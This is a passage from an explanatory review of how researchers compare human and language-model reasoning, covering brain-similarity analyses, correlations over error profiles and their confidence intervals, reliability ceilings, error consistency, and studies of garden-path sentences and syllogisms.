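The last row shows that a correlation as high as 0.459 can evidently arise from noise. The items came in random order, so participants could not have known which pattern was coming, and their EEG before an item should be unrelated to it. Yet over the temporal electrodes, at the sides of the head, this earlier EEG correlated with the models at 0.459, higher than the EEG recorded there while people inspected the sequence. The frontal result is larger and was significant in its own test, but the average over all five regions was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests (p = 0.121).

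The match was much weaker for individual participants, with a mean frontal correlation of 0.188. One person's EEG is noisy, and averaging over 24 people removes much of the noise. The participants did not closely resemble one another either. On average, each person's frontal matrix had a correlation of 0.238 with the average of everyone else's (95% confidence interval 0.075 to 0.388). This similarity between people is a *human ceiling*, which limits how closely a model can be expected to match them. The models come fairly close to the ceiling, but it is so low that coming close means little.

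Brain similarity also ranks the models in a different order from accuracy or error profile. In the revision, each model's average over the five regions lies between 0.356 and 0.500, and Pinier and colleagues note that the order differs from the behavioural one. The difference is clearer in the conference report, which used electrodes at the back of the head. There, Phi-4 had the highest brain similarity but an accuracy of 32%, while brain similarity was 0.39 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.32 for the DeepSeek model. The models are close together on this measure, so their exact order may mean little. But brain similarity clearly didn't pick out the models that solved the task, or those whose errors were most like people's. This may be because brain similarity concerns how a solver takes in the sequence, whereas accuracy also depends on what the solver does with it afterwards.

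### What similar matrices can hide

Pinier and colleagues name visual complexity as a possible confound. A row with five different icons looks busier than a row with two, and a brain or a model could respond to that without working out any rule. Such responses could easily produce a correlation across the eight patterns. For example, one hypothetical system might register only how many different icons a row contains, and another only how often an icon stands next to an identical one. The table of patterns gives both counts. If the dissimilarity between two patterns is the difference in the count, the matrices of these two systems correlate at 0.40, even though they respond to different features and neither could complete a sequence.

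Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) call this a "mimic effect" in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. They compared two artificial systems with known formulas, one based on the straight-line distance between stimuli and the other on the angle between them. For a set of birds and bicycles, distance and angle happened to be closely related, and the two systems' matrices correlated strongly. For dogs and aeroplanes, distance and angle were not closely related, and the correlation was low, although neither system had changed. Testing the models and participants on new patterns, in which the number of icons and the number of repeats vary independently of the rule, would help to exclude such an effect.

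Eye movements are another concern. Frontal electrodes sit closest to the eyes, which produce voltages when they move, and people probably scan a mirrored sequence differently from a repeated one. The researchers removed the signals that an automatic classifier attributed to eyes and muscles, which reduces the problem but may not eliminate it. They also compared the EEG matrices with five measures of timing and gaze, such as response time and the number of fixations, but they note that these correlations can't identify the cause of the shared structure.

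Even with perfect recordings, there would be a more basic difficulty, which is that networks can give the same outputs while differing in the dissimilarities between their hidden representations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied small networks that turn an input *x* into hidden activity *h* = *W₁x* and then into an output *y* = *W₂h*, where *W₁* and *W₂* are tables of connection strengths. Multiplying *W₁* by any invertible matrix *Q*, and *W₂* by its inverse, leaves every output the same, because *W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x* = *W₂W₁x*. But the hidden activity becomes *Qh*, and unless *Q* only rotates or reflects it, the dissimilarities between stimuli can change. For instance, a hidden unit can be made ten times as active if its outgoing connections are made ten times weaker. Braun and colleagues even arranged the hidden activity in the shape of an elephant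 without changing the network's outputs. They also showed that networks with the same hidden representations can compute different things.

The same work offers some support for comparing representations. Braun and colleagues found that networks must use representations that reflect the task if they have to keep working when their connection strengths vary at random. Brains presumably face this kind of noise, so a match between a brain and a model could mean that both represent the patterns in a robust way. It still would not show that they compute the answer by the same steps. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) similarly warns that standard similarity measures cannot distinguish shared circuits from matching aggregate outputs.

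Pinier and colleagues accept this limit. In the revised abstract they report a correspondence "without establishing that humans and LLMs use the same reasoning mechanisms". The first version noted that their sample was small, that people saw pictures while the models read words, and that their method can locate information in a model but reveals little about how the model produces it. To investigate how, they suggested disabling or altering parts of the model to see what changes.

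### How the revision changed the results

The first version had the same experiment and eight models, but a much weaker brain result. The frontal correlations ranged from about 0.17 to 0.25, and none was statistically significant. Pinier and colleagues argued that their test might be too strict for such small matrices. They also relied on a second test, in which the eight correlations were higher for the fixation EEG than for the other two segments. But these were hardly eight independent results, because all eight models were compared with the same human matrix and the models' own matrices were very similar. In the revision, the authors treat the models as a fixed set and state that their tests do not establish a difference between the types of EEG.

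The rise from about 0.21 to 0.609 came from processing the recordings differently. The first version describes averaging all fixations within a trial, whereas the revision excludes fixations on the answer options and builds a separate matrix for each session before averaging. The revision also replaces separate tests for each model with one test of their average. These choices are reasonable, and the new procedure may well have detected a signal that the old one obscured. But the result is less secure because it nearly tripled when the same data were processed differently.

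The profile correlations also changed. In the conference report, the correlation with people was 0.72 for Qwen2.5-72B, 0.71 for the DeepSeek model, 0.67 for Phi-4 and 0.27 for Llama-3.3-70B. In the revision, Phi-4 has the highest correlation and Llama-3.3-70B rises to 0.42. The models' overall accuracies are the same in both, so the change probably comes from the human profile, which now weights every participant equally. Average human accuracy differs by only 0.19 points between the first version and the revision. Llama-3.3-70B is the least human-like of the four in every version, but the order of the other three depends on how the researchers average the human results.

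Pinier and colleagues became more cautious in their conclusions even as the reported numbers grew. In a 2026 workshop abstract based on the first version, they wrote that language models "might mirror human brain mechanisms in abstract reasoning", a claim they dropped in the revision. They now call the frontal match their single primary hypothesis, but they had already analysed recordings from this experiment twice before doing so, first at the back of the head and then at the front. The p-value of 0.010 is not adjusted for those earlier analyses. They have published the EEG, eye-tracking and behavioural data, so others can check how much the result depends on the processing. A stronger test would apply the revised procedure, unchanged, to new participants.

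## How far a correlation over a few categories can be trusted

A profile correlation has one data point per category, no matter how many answers each category contains. Pinier and colleagues analysed 8,400 human answers but calculated each profile correlation from eight pairs of numbers.

### The Fisher interval

Suppose that the eight patterns are a random sample from a much larger set. Another sample would have given a different correlation, and a confidence interval indicates how different it might be. The usual method starts with the Fisher transformation, which stretches the scale near -1 and 1, where the correlations from repeated samples bunch together:

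z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

The standard error of *z* is about 1/√(n − 3), where *n* is the number of categories, so the 95% interval is z ± 1.96/√(n − 3). The formula r = (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1) turns each end back into a correlation. Qwen2.5-72B has a correlation of 0.75 over eight categories, so *z* is 0.973 and the margin is 1.96/√5, or 0.877. The interval for *z* runs from 0.096 to 1.850, which corresponds to correlations from 0.10 to 0.95.

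The table applies the same calculation to other correlations. The last is from *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026), which tested people and models on everyday cause and effect.

| Model and test | Categories | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, abstract patterns | 8 | 0.78 | 0.17 to 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, abstract patterns | 8 | 0.75 | 0.10 to 0.95 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, abstract patterns | 8 | 0.42 | -0.40 to 0.87 |
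| GPT-5 (low thinking), sentence types | 7 | 0.67 | -0.17 to 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-12B, everyday cause and effect | 22 | 0.89 | 0.75 to 0.95 |

Eight categories are too few to separate a strong match from a weak one. The confidence interval for Llama-3.3-70B covers almost everything from a moderate mismatch to a close match, and most of the interval for Qwen2.5-72B lies inside it. On the four garden path types, GPT-5's correlation with people is 0.93, but the interval runs from about -0.3 to almost 1. With three categories, the interval can't be computed because its formula divides by zero.

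Even the interval for 22 categories may be too narrow, because the formula assumes the categories are independent. Studdiford and Lupyan had 11 categories, each with two forms of question. If the two forms of a category tend to be easy or hard together, there are fewer than 22 independent data points. With only 11, the interval would be 0.62 to 0.97.

Choosing the best of many models also inflates a correlation. Suppose 31 models, as many as Amouyal and colleagues tested, had profiles unrelated to the human one and to each other. With seven categories, the highest of their correlations would typically be about 0.77. Gemma-4-12B was the best match among 46 models, with a correlation of 0.89 over 22 categories. The best of 46 unrelated profiles would typically reach only about 0.47 over that many categories, so selection can't explain Gemma's result.

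### Comparing two models with the same people

With eight categories, a correlation differs significantly from zero at the 5% level only if it is above about 0.71 or below -0.71. Qwen2.5-72B passes this threshold and Llama-3.3-70B does not, but this doesn't show that Qwen's errors are more human. Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *cocor*, warn that many researchers wrongly infer that two correlations differ because only one is significant. García-Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, illustrates the mistake with two correlations from samples of 120 observations. The correlation of 0.180 is significant and the one of 0.179 is not, although they are nearly equal.

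Checking whether the two Fisher intervals overlap is not a proper test either, because both correlations use the same human profile. If human accuracy on one pattern happens to be unusually high, both correlations are affected, and if the two models have similar profiles, they are affected in similar ways. A test for *dependent correlations* allows for this. García-Pérez compared ten such tests in simulations, found that five had the wrong rate of false alarms, and prefers one by Williams:

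t = (r₁ − r₂) √{(n − 3)(1 + r₁₂) / [2R + r̄²(1 − r₁₂)³(n − 3)/(n − 1)]}

*r₁* and *r₂* are the two models' correlations with people, *r̄* is their mean, and *r₁₂* is the correlation between the models' profiles. *R* is 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂² + 2r₁r₂r₁₂. The researcher compares the result with a *t* distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom.

Whether the difference between Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B is significant depends on *r₁₂*, the correlation between the two models' profiles, which García-Pérez notes papers rarely report. If *r₁₂* were 0.5, *t* would be 1.09 and the p-value about 0.32. If it were 0.8, the p-value would be about 0.11. The difference would be significant only if *r₁₂* were about 0.85 or more, and given the other two correlations, it can't be above 0.92. The models' answers are public, so anyone can calculate the actual value. However, the simulations used samples of at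 least 20 observations, so they don't show how well the test works with eight.

Such comparisons are practical with more categories. *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* compares how well several models fit average human responses in 24 conditions. It uses the *cocor* software to run ten tests for each comparison, and at least eight of the ten agree every time.

### Fixed or sampled categories

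The Fisher interval accounts for the uncertainty in generalizing to new categories. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* distinguishes generalizing to new measurements, to new subjects and to new conditions, which here are the categories. A researcher who only wants to know about the seven sentence types in the reading test can treat them as fixed. The uncertainty then comes only from the people, the items and the model's answers, so the interval can be far narrower.

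Most of the human accuracies in the reading test are based on about 400 answers, so chance variation in them is about two or three percentage points. If new people read the same sentences and GPT-5's accuracies stayed the same, its correlation of 0.67 would probably fall between about 0.52 and 0.81. The Fisher interval for new sentence types is much wider, from -0.17 to 0.95.

The appropriate interval depends on the claim. *Grounding the data* argues that studies correlating statistics of US states should not use the usual p-values when their sample includes nearly the whole population, and that their results concern only states, not the human mind. Likewise, a claim about "abstract reasoning" goes beyond eight patterns. The Fisher interval is closer to what such a claim needs, but it is still optimistic because researchers choose their categories by hand, not at random.

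A permutation test, like the one Pinier and colleagues applied to their EEG data, also keeps the categories fixed. It tests whether the match depends on pairing the right categories. But four categories have only 24 possible orders, so even a perfect match has a p-value of 1/24, or about 0.04. With three categories, the p-value can't fall below 1/6.

### Noise in the human profile

If the human accuracies are imprecise, even a model with exactly the right profile will not correlate perfectly with them. To measure their *reliability*, researchers usually divide the participants at random into two halves, calculate an error profile for each half, and correlate the two. Each half contains only half the data, so the result understates the reliability of the full profile. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for this:

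reliability = 2r_half / (1 + r_half)

If the two halves of the data correlate at 0.67, the reliability of the full data is about 0.80. A single split may give an unusually high or low correlation by chance, so researchers average over many splits, as *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) describes. Averaging doesn't add categories, however, and a split-half correlation over eight categories is an imprecise estimate of the correlation over new ones.

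A model's profile also has a reliability, because its accuracies depend on which items and prompts the researcher happened to choose. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), a study of networks that predict how authentic images look to people, measures reliability as the average correlation between the predictions of ten variants of a network. For a language model, one could compare profiles from different prompts or from two halves of the items. Noise on either side pulls the observed correlation towards zero:

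observed r = true r × √(human reliability × model reliability)

The true correlation is the one that unlimited data would give. If it is 0.90, and the reliabilities are 0.8 for the humans and 0.9 for the model, the observed correlation will be about 0.76. A model without noise could reach at most the square root of the human reliability, here 0.89, which is one version of the human ceiling.

The formula helps show whether noise could explain a low correlation. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) examines whether irrelevant text in a prompt disturbs different language models on the same questions, and finds correlations between models close to zero. For one benchmark, the paper calculates that noise would reduce a correlation by at most a quarter, so a true correlation of 0.30 would still appear as at least 0.22. It concludes that the irrelevant text really does disturb different models on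 different questions.

In the reading test, noise in the human answers matters little. The seven human accuracies have a variance of about 99 squared percentage points, and sampling noise should account for about 5 of that. This gives a reliability of about 0.94 and a ceiling of about 0.97 on a model's correlation with the human accuracies, so a shortage of human respondents does not explain GPT-5's low correlation of 0.67.

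Studies that average a handful of ratings for each item can be much noisier. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) reports a split-half correlation of 0.356 for people's ratings of images, which gives a reliability of 0.525. Even the best possible model would then be expected to correlate with the average ratings at only about 0.72. (The paper prints 0.737, but the square root of 0.525 is 0.725.) A single rating had a reliability of only 0.138, so by the general Spearman-Brown formula, a reliability of 0.90 would take 57 ratings per image. *SCRIBE* (2026), which collected ratings of 323 items, estimates that reaching 0.90 would take 14 raters per item when the items appear without context and 25 to 29 when they appear in context.

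Some researchers divide the observed correlation by √(human reliability × model reliability) to estimate the true correlation. The result can be misleading when the reliabilities are rough estimates, and it can exceed 1. For example, an observed correlation of 0.90 with estimated reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.9 becomes 1.13. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) avoids this by reporting the uncorrected correlation alongside the correlation between two halves of the human data.

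Individual people also fall short of the ceiling for a perfect model. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), the average fluency scores from 80 trained raters had a reliability of 0.979, so a perfect model could reach a correlation of 0.99 with them. A single rater's scores correlated with the average at only 0.62. A model with a correlation of 0.8 would match the average better than a typical rater does but still fall well short of the ceiling. To compare a model with individual people, one should also leave each person out of the average used to judge that person. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* uses the correlation calculated this way as a lower bound for the ceiling, and the correlation with the person included as an upper bound. In the EEG data of Pinier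 and colleagues, including each participant raises the mean frontal correlation from 0.238 to 0.359.

### Accuracy near 100% or near chance

When a model's accuracy is very high, it varies little across categories, so noise makes up more of the measured variation. With 50 items per category, an accuracy of *p* has a standard error of √[p(1 − p)/50]. Suppose a model averages 70% and its true accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 points across categories. The standard error is about 6.5 points, and the reliability of its accuracy profile is 15²/(15² + 6.5²), or 0.84. If a stronger model averages 98% and its true accuracies have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error is about 2 points and the reliability is about 0.36.

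If each model's true correlation with a perfectly measured human profile is 0.90, the observed correlation will tend to be about 0.83 for the first model and about 0.54 for the second. The second, stronger model would then look less human, even though its order of difficulty fits the human one equally well. Harder items or graded probabilities would restore some of the lost range in its scores.

When a model scores near chance, its accuracy can vary widely between categories through luck alone. A program that guesses on all eight patterns will get a correlation with people above 0.71 or below -0.71 about one time in 20. Phi-4 averaged 32%, where guessing gives 25%. If it were equally good at two patterns, its measured accuracies on them would still differ by more than 18 percentage points about one time in 20. Its correlation of 0.78 therefore needs more support than the same figure from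 a model that solves most of the items.

A model with the same accuracy in every category, like Llama-2-70B on the short puzzles, has no defined correlation with people. Recording the correlation as zero would be a mistake, because zero means that the two profiles vary but are unrelated. Hou and colleagues had a similar problem in a task where models classified strings of letters and bet a low or a high amount on each answer. They wanted to compare accuracy on high and low bets, but 37 of the 54 models always bet the same amount, so they left the comparison undefined for those models.

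### Correlation and agreement

A Pearson correlation ignores differences in average and spread, so a model far less accurate than people can still have a correlation of 1 with them. Geirhos and colleagues left this measure out of their comparison of people and networks because it doesn't measure agreement.

One can see what a correlation leaves out by splitting the average squared difference between two profiles into three parts:

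mean of (m_k − h_k)² = (m̄ − h̄)² + (s_m − s_h)² + 2 s_m s_h (1 − r)

Here *s_m* and *s_h* are the standard deviations of the model's and people's accuracies across categories, calculated by dividing by *n*. The first part comes from the difference in average accuracy, the second comes from the difference in spread, and only the third depends on the correlation. For people and GPT-5 in the reading test, the mean squared difference is 1,879. The difference in average accuracy accounts for 78% of it, the difference in spread for 14%, and the imperfect correlation for 8%.

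A profile correlation should therefore appear together with a measure of absolute difference. The simplest is the average gap per category, which is 38 points for GPT-5. The square root of the mean squared difference, 43 points, gives more weight to large gaps. The *concordance correlation* combines both kinds of information by reducing the correlation when average or spread differs:

concordance = 2 s_m s_h r / [s_m² + s_h² + (m̄ − h̄)²]

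It equals 1 only when the two profiles are identical. For GPT-5 it is about 0.14, compared with a Pearson correlation of 0.67.

The correlation between people and models can be perfect even when an effect is much larger in the models. In the Stroop task, participants name a colour while ignoring a word that may name a different one. Hou and colleagues found that a conflicting word lowered human accuracy from 97.6% to 92.5%, and the models' average accuracy from 92.6% to 55.5%. The correlation across these two conditions is 1, but the models' drop is about seven times as large. Hou and colleagues also measure how far each model is from the human average, in standard deviations between people. On seven of their 13 tasks, more than 70% of the models were over one standard deviation away. They caution that this measure makes models look closer to people on tasks where people differ a lot from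 one another.

### Averages can hide the opposite pattern

In 1950 the sociologist W. S. Robinson compared literacy and birthplace in the United States. *Irrationality in humans and creativity in AI* recounts that states with a larger share of foreign-born residents had higher literacy, although immigrants were less likely to be literate than people born in the country. Immigrants tended to settle in states where literacy was already high. Statisticians call a correlation between group averages an *ecological correlation*. A profile correlation is an ecological correlation in which the groups are categories instead of states, and their members are items instead of residents.

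Suppose a researcher has a difficulty score for every item, for people and for a model, such as the share of people who solve it and the probability the model gives to the right answer. Let *B_h* and *B_m* be the shares of the variance between items that come from differences between categories. Then

r_items = r_categories √(B_h B_m) + r_within √[(1 − B_h)(1 − B_m)]

where *r_within* is the correlation between items after subtracting each category's average. If both shares are 20%, the profile correlation is 0.90 and the items within categories are unrelated, the correlation over all items is only 0.18. If *r_within* is -0.3, it is -0.06, and the sign has reversed as it did for Robinson. Error profiles alone can't rule this out. As *What can ecological studies tell us about death?* explains, Robinson showed that the same group totals can arise from many different combinations of individual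 cases, just as two solvers with equal accuracy in a category may have missed different items.

Davidson (2025), in *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, shows how strongly grouping can affect real results. He gave 1,854 people and six models pairs of invented social media posts and asked which was more likely to break a hate speech policy. He then correlated how long people took with how much reasoning the models wrote. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.19 over single decisions. They rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 when he averaged the decisions within 28 groups, based on the kinds of offensive language in the two posts.

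When Davidson assigned the decisions at random to groups of the same size, the correlations stayed at about 0.14 to 0.19, so averaging alone did not cause this rise. Averaging over random groups removes the signal along with the noise, whereas averaging over groups that share a relevant feature keeps the signal. The high correlation is therefore evidence that people and models respond similarly to the kinds of language in the two posts, but we can infer little from it about whether they find the same individual decisions hard. Researchers choose categories because they expect them to differ in difficulty, so profile correlations will often be much higher than correlations over items.

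The easiest way to check whether a correlation depends on a single category is to recompute it with each category left out in turn. For GPT-5 and the seven sentence types, leaving out the subject/object sentences lowers the correlation from 0.67 to 0.47, and leaving out reduced relatives raises it to 0.84. In Davidson's data, leaving out the pairs in which both posts contained the same kind of language, which were especially slow for both people and models, lowered the correlations to between 0.72 and 0.88. A correlation is more convincing if it remains high without its most extreme cases. The same check on the abstract patterns would show how much their correlation depends on ABCDEEDC.

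### What to report

Researchers should publish both error profiles in full, with the number of items, people and answers behind each accuracy. Readers can then calculate the correlation, its Fisher interval, the effect of leaving out a category, the absolute differences and the correlation between any two models. They also need individual human answers to estimate reliability. Readers can't tell from the profiles how many models, prompts and scoring methods the researchers tried, or whether they chose the categories before seeing the results, so the researchers should report this in the text.

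A sound report of GPT-5's result on its low thinking setting would give the correlation of 0.67 over seven sentence types, with an interval of -0.17 to 0.95 for new types and one of about 0.52 to 0.81 for new readers of the same sentences. It would also state that the human profile has a reliability of about 0.94, that leaving out one type gives correlations from 0.47 to 0.84, and that GPT-5 was one of 31 models. It would include the difference in accuracy as well, since GPT-5 was more accurate than people on every type, by an average of 38 points.

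## Comparing single problems and particular wrong answers

A model and a group of people can have closely matching error profiles but still miss different items or give different wrong answers. To find such differences, researchers use error consistency to compare solvers item by item, or they compare *response distributions*, which record how often solvers give each possible answer.

### Error consistency

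Two solvers who are both usually right will agree on most items even if they have nothing else in common. Geirhos and colleagues therefore compare two quantities. The *observed overlap* is the share of items that both solvers get right or both get wrong. The *expected overlap* is the share on which two independent solvers with the same accuracies would agree in this way. If the accuracies are *p₁* and *p₂*, independent solvers are both right on *p₁p₂* of the items and both wrong on (1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*), so

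c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

For two solvers at 80%, this is 0.64 + 0.04, or 0.68. The overlap can't exceed 1, which leaves 1 − c_exp as the room above chance. *Cohen's kappa*, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 to measure agreement between people who classify the same cases, is the fraction of this room that the observed overlap fills:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

If the observed overlap is 0.76, kappa is 0.08/0.32, or 0.25. A kappa of 0 means the solvers agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 means they miss exactly the same items.

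On a test of 100 items, each of these solvers makes 20 errors. An overlap of 0.76 means that they differ on 24 items. Each solver therefore makes 12 errors that the other doesn't, and they share the remaining eight. Independent solvers would share about four. If the two solvers shared none, kappa would be -0.25, its lowest possible value at these accuracies.

Chance alone can produce a kappa well above or below zero on a short test. For independent solvers of equal accuracy, kappa's standard deviation is about 1/√n, where *n* is the number of items. A kappa of 0.25 is therefore clearly above chance with 100 items, but not with 40. Geirhos and colleagues estimate the range that chance produces by simulating independent solvers, because the formula in Cohen's original paper, which many researchers still use, is wrong.

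Their own results, from 2020, concern image-recognition networks that are now old. They compared 16 networks with ten people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second and sorted it into one of 16 categories. In the largest experiment, 1,280 pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. The average kappa was 0.331 between pairs of people and 0.068, barely above chance, between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. Another network, CORnet-S, was no closer to people than ResNet-50 was, although its designers had modelled it on the primate visual system, and the kappa between the two networks was 0.711.

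In the experiments with line drawings and silhouettes, networks also agreed with one another more than people did. Better networks were more consistent with people on silhouettes, but not on line drawings or on pictures with mixed shapes and textures. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and networks very probably used different strategies.

### How accuracy and response bias distort kappa

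Kappa corrects for chance agreement but still depends on the solvers' accuracies, as Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) show in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*. If one solver's accuracy is higher than the other's by *d*, the two must differ on at least a fraction *d* of the items, and kappa can't be higher than (1 − d)²/(1 + d²). On the silhouettes, people were on average 21 points more accurate than the networks, so a typical kappa between them could not have been above 0.60, even if their errors had overlapped as much as possible.

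The highest possible kappa is much lower when one solver is nearly perfect. Suppose a person scores 75%, a language model scores 98%, and the person misses every item the model misses. The model's errors then match the person's as closely as possible, yet the expected overlap is 0.74, the observed overlap is 0.77, and kappa is only 0.12. A low kappa between people and a strong model is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports the highest value that the two accuracies allow.

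A shared preference for certain answers has the opposite effect. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer "yes". Two solvers each know 60% of the answers, independently of each other, and answer "yes" whenever they don't know. They get all 50 "yes" questions right and miss 20 of the 50 "no" questions, so both score 80%. They share about eight errors, which again gives a kappa of 0.25, but here all of the apparent similarity comes from answering "yes" when unsure.

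Qian and colleagues found this problem in the image experiments. The networks had learned 1,000 narrow classes, such as individual dog breeds, and the researchers had averaged the probabilities of related classes to get the 16 categories. The averaging made the networks favour some categories heavily. When Qian and colleagues replaced it with a classifier trained on each network's internal activity, the networks no longer appeared so unusually alike.

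Qian and colleagues propose *decision variable correlation* as a measure that avoids both distortions. It relies on signal detection theory, which describes a choice between two answers, such as cat or dog, as a comparison between an internal quantity, called the decision variable, and a cutoff. Two solvers can have the same decision variable but different cutoffs, for example if one favours "dog". To estimate the decision variable, Qian and colleagues find the direction in a network's activity that best separates cats from dogs, then measure how far each picture lies along it. They do the same with recordings from a monkey's neurons. They then correlate the two sets of values over pictures of the same class, such as all the cats, so that the result doesn't merely reflect that both solvers can tell cats from dogs.

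On 3,200 pictures, the two monkeys' decision variables had a correlation of 0.57, while the correlation between monkeys and 43 networks averaged 0.29. Kappa gave a similar ranking once the classifiers were free of strong biases, with 0.22 between the monkeys, 0.13 between networks and monkeys, and 0.23 between networks. The correction thus undermines the claim that networks are far more alike than animals are, but supports the claim that networks differ from brains. The comparison among animals is uncertain because it rests on only two monkeys.

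Applying this version to people and language models would require recording from human brains and assuming that people use the information in those recordings optimally. An older version, by Sebastian and Geisler, estimates the correlation from choices alone but works only when there are two possible answers. It could be used on yes-or-no reading questions, where people and models may share a tendency to answer "yes".

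### Six conditions and single sentences

A study of garden path sentences from February 2025 shows how much the choice between categories and items can matter. Amouyal and colleagues used 228 sentences in six conditions, before they went on to the test with seven sentence types. The sentences varied in three ways:

- The order of the clauses could create a garden path, as in "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", or avoid one.
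- The noun could be a plausible object of the verb, like the deer, or an implausible one, like a child.
- The verb could normally call for an object, like "hunted", or be complete without one, like "washed" in "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly".

Ten people answered a question about the tempting misreading of each sentence, with an average accuracy of 37.0%. People averaged 95.4% on simple questions about the same sentences, such as whether the deer ran into the woods. All three factors affected people's accuracy, and the plausibility of the noun mattered more than the order of the clauses.

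The researchers gave the same questions to models from five families and scored each model by the probability it assigned to the correct answer. Every model had a high Spearman correlation with human performance across the six conditions, and model size made little difference. Larger models did match the human order of difficulty better in every family when the comparison was between single sentences.

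For single sentences, the researchers used the *Kendall correlation*, which is based on whether the same item in each pair is harder for both solvers. In its simplest form, it is the number of pairs on which the solvers agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. The 228 sentences give 25,878 pairs, compared with only 15 for the six conditions. The researchers chose a version that handles ties, which are common because an accuracy based on ten people can take only 11 values.

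Conditions designed to differ in difficulty can make very different models look alike. Even a small model may have learned that men hunt deer more often than children, which would be enough to separate some of the conditions. Predicting which of two plausible sentences misleads more readers takes finer knowledge. The Kendall correlation covers all the sentences, so it also includes differences between conditions. But the small models already ranked the conditions well, so the large models probably did better because they predicted differences within conditions more accurately, which is also how Amouyal and colleagues interpret the result.

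Noise in the human data limits the correlation for single sentences. If 37% of readers would understand a sentence, an accuracy estimate based on ten answers has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so even a perfect model of human difficulty would fall well short of a Kendall correlation of 1. Differences between models are still informative, since all of them are compared with the same human data.

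A model's scores on individual sentences also helped predict which ones it would handle correctly in another task. Amouyal and colleagues asked models to split each sentence into two, such as "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." They then paired sentences that a model had split correctly with sentences that it had not. In about 70% of these pairs on average, the model had given the correct answer to the earlier question a higher probability for the sentence it split correctly, compared with 50% expected by chance. The scores therefore partly reflect how a model handles the sentence itself, and not only how it responds to one question.

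### Which wrong conclusion people and models draw

Kappa and Kendall correlations treat all wrong answers alike. *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) compares the wrong answers themselves. A *syllogism* draws a conclusion from two premises that share a term. For example, if some bakers are chemists and every baker is an artist, then some artists are chemists. Each premise can have one of four forms (all, some, none, some are not) and can mention its two terms in either order. That gives eight possibilities per premise and 64 forms of syllogism.

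The human data came from an earlier online experiment in which 139 people responded once to each form. They chose from eight conclusions and "nothing follows", which is the correct response to 37 of the forms. Eisape and colleagues filled the forms with 30 sets of unrelated nouns to make 1,920 problems. They gave these to four sizes of Google's PaLM 2, which they told to think step by step, and repeated the test with Meta's Llama 2. Both model families date from 2023, and the researchers used versions that had not been further trained to suit human preferences.

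The PaLM 2 models almost never chose "nothing follows", so their accuracy was close to zero on the 37 forms where it is correct. People also avoid this answer, but much less strongly. Most of the comparisons therefore use only the other 27 forms, on which people scored about 50% and the best model about 75%. Counting all 64 forms would reduce that model's score to roughly 32%. The models avoided "nothing follows" partly because of how they were questioned, since a different method could get them to choose it.

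The PaLM 2 models did poorly on those of the 27 forms that were also hard for people, but the larger models solved several that most people get wrong. Llama 2 had about the same overall accuracy as people but failed on some forms that people find easy, such as "some A are B, all B are C", which implies that some A are C.

To compare all the answers, Eisape and colleagues calculated how often people and each model drew each of the eight conclusions from each form, then correlated each model's 216 frequencies with those of people. People are right about half the time, so a solver that is always right will partly match them. The baseline was therefore a perfectly logical solver that picks at random among the valid conclusions. Its correlation with people was relatively low because it never makes a human error. The PaLM 2 models had fairly high correlations. The second-largest had the highest,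 even though it was more accurate than people, so some of its similarity to them must come from its wrong answers.

These correlations may still overstate how similar the errors are. For any given premises, most of the eight conclusions are implausible, and both people and models will rarely choose them. This agreement raises the correlation over all 216 numbers. More specific tests avoid this problem.

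One such test is to look for errors that most people make. When people do badly on a syllogism, their answers usually vary a lot. But from "no artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists", most people conclude that no artists are chemists. This is wrong, since an artist could be a chemist without being a baker. Only 3% of people draw the correct conclusion, that some chemists are not artists, which follows because the bakers are chemists and none of them is an artist.

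To find such cases systematically, the researchers measured the *entropy* of the answers, which is zero if everyone gives the same answer and highest if the answers are evenly spread. They looked for forms with unusually low entropy given their low accuracy. The three clearest human cases also stood out in the PaLM 2 models, and larger models resembled humans more closely across all 27 forms.

The models also showed a human bias unrelated to logic. People prefer conclusions that begin with A when the premises run from A to B and B to C, and conclusions that begin with C when the premises run from B to A and C to B. All four PaLM 2 models had the same preferences, somewhat more strongly than people.

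Finally, Eisape and colleagues compared the language models with mReasoner, a program that simulates a theory of human reasoning. It represents a few individuals who fit the premises and draws a conclusion from them. One of its settings determines how often it then searches for a counterexample. They ran 923 versions with different settings and found that larger PaLM 2 models gave answers more like those of versions that search often. The pattern remained after they removed all the correct answers, so it isn't just a result of higher accuracy. But the comparison uses only outputs, and they note that the language models may reason in a way that no theory of human reasoning describes.

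### Newer models on syllogisms

Later models make far fewer errors. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) asked 14 models whether the conclusion of each of 160 syllogisms follows. Six models scored above 95%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 99.6%. The best models almost never accepted an invalid conclusion. However, this task is easier than choosing among nine responses, so the improvement over PaLM 2 can't be measured exactly.

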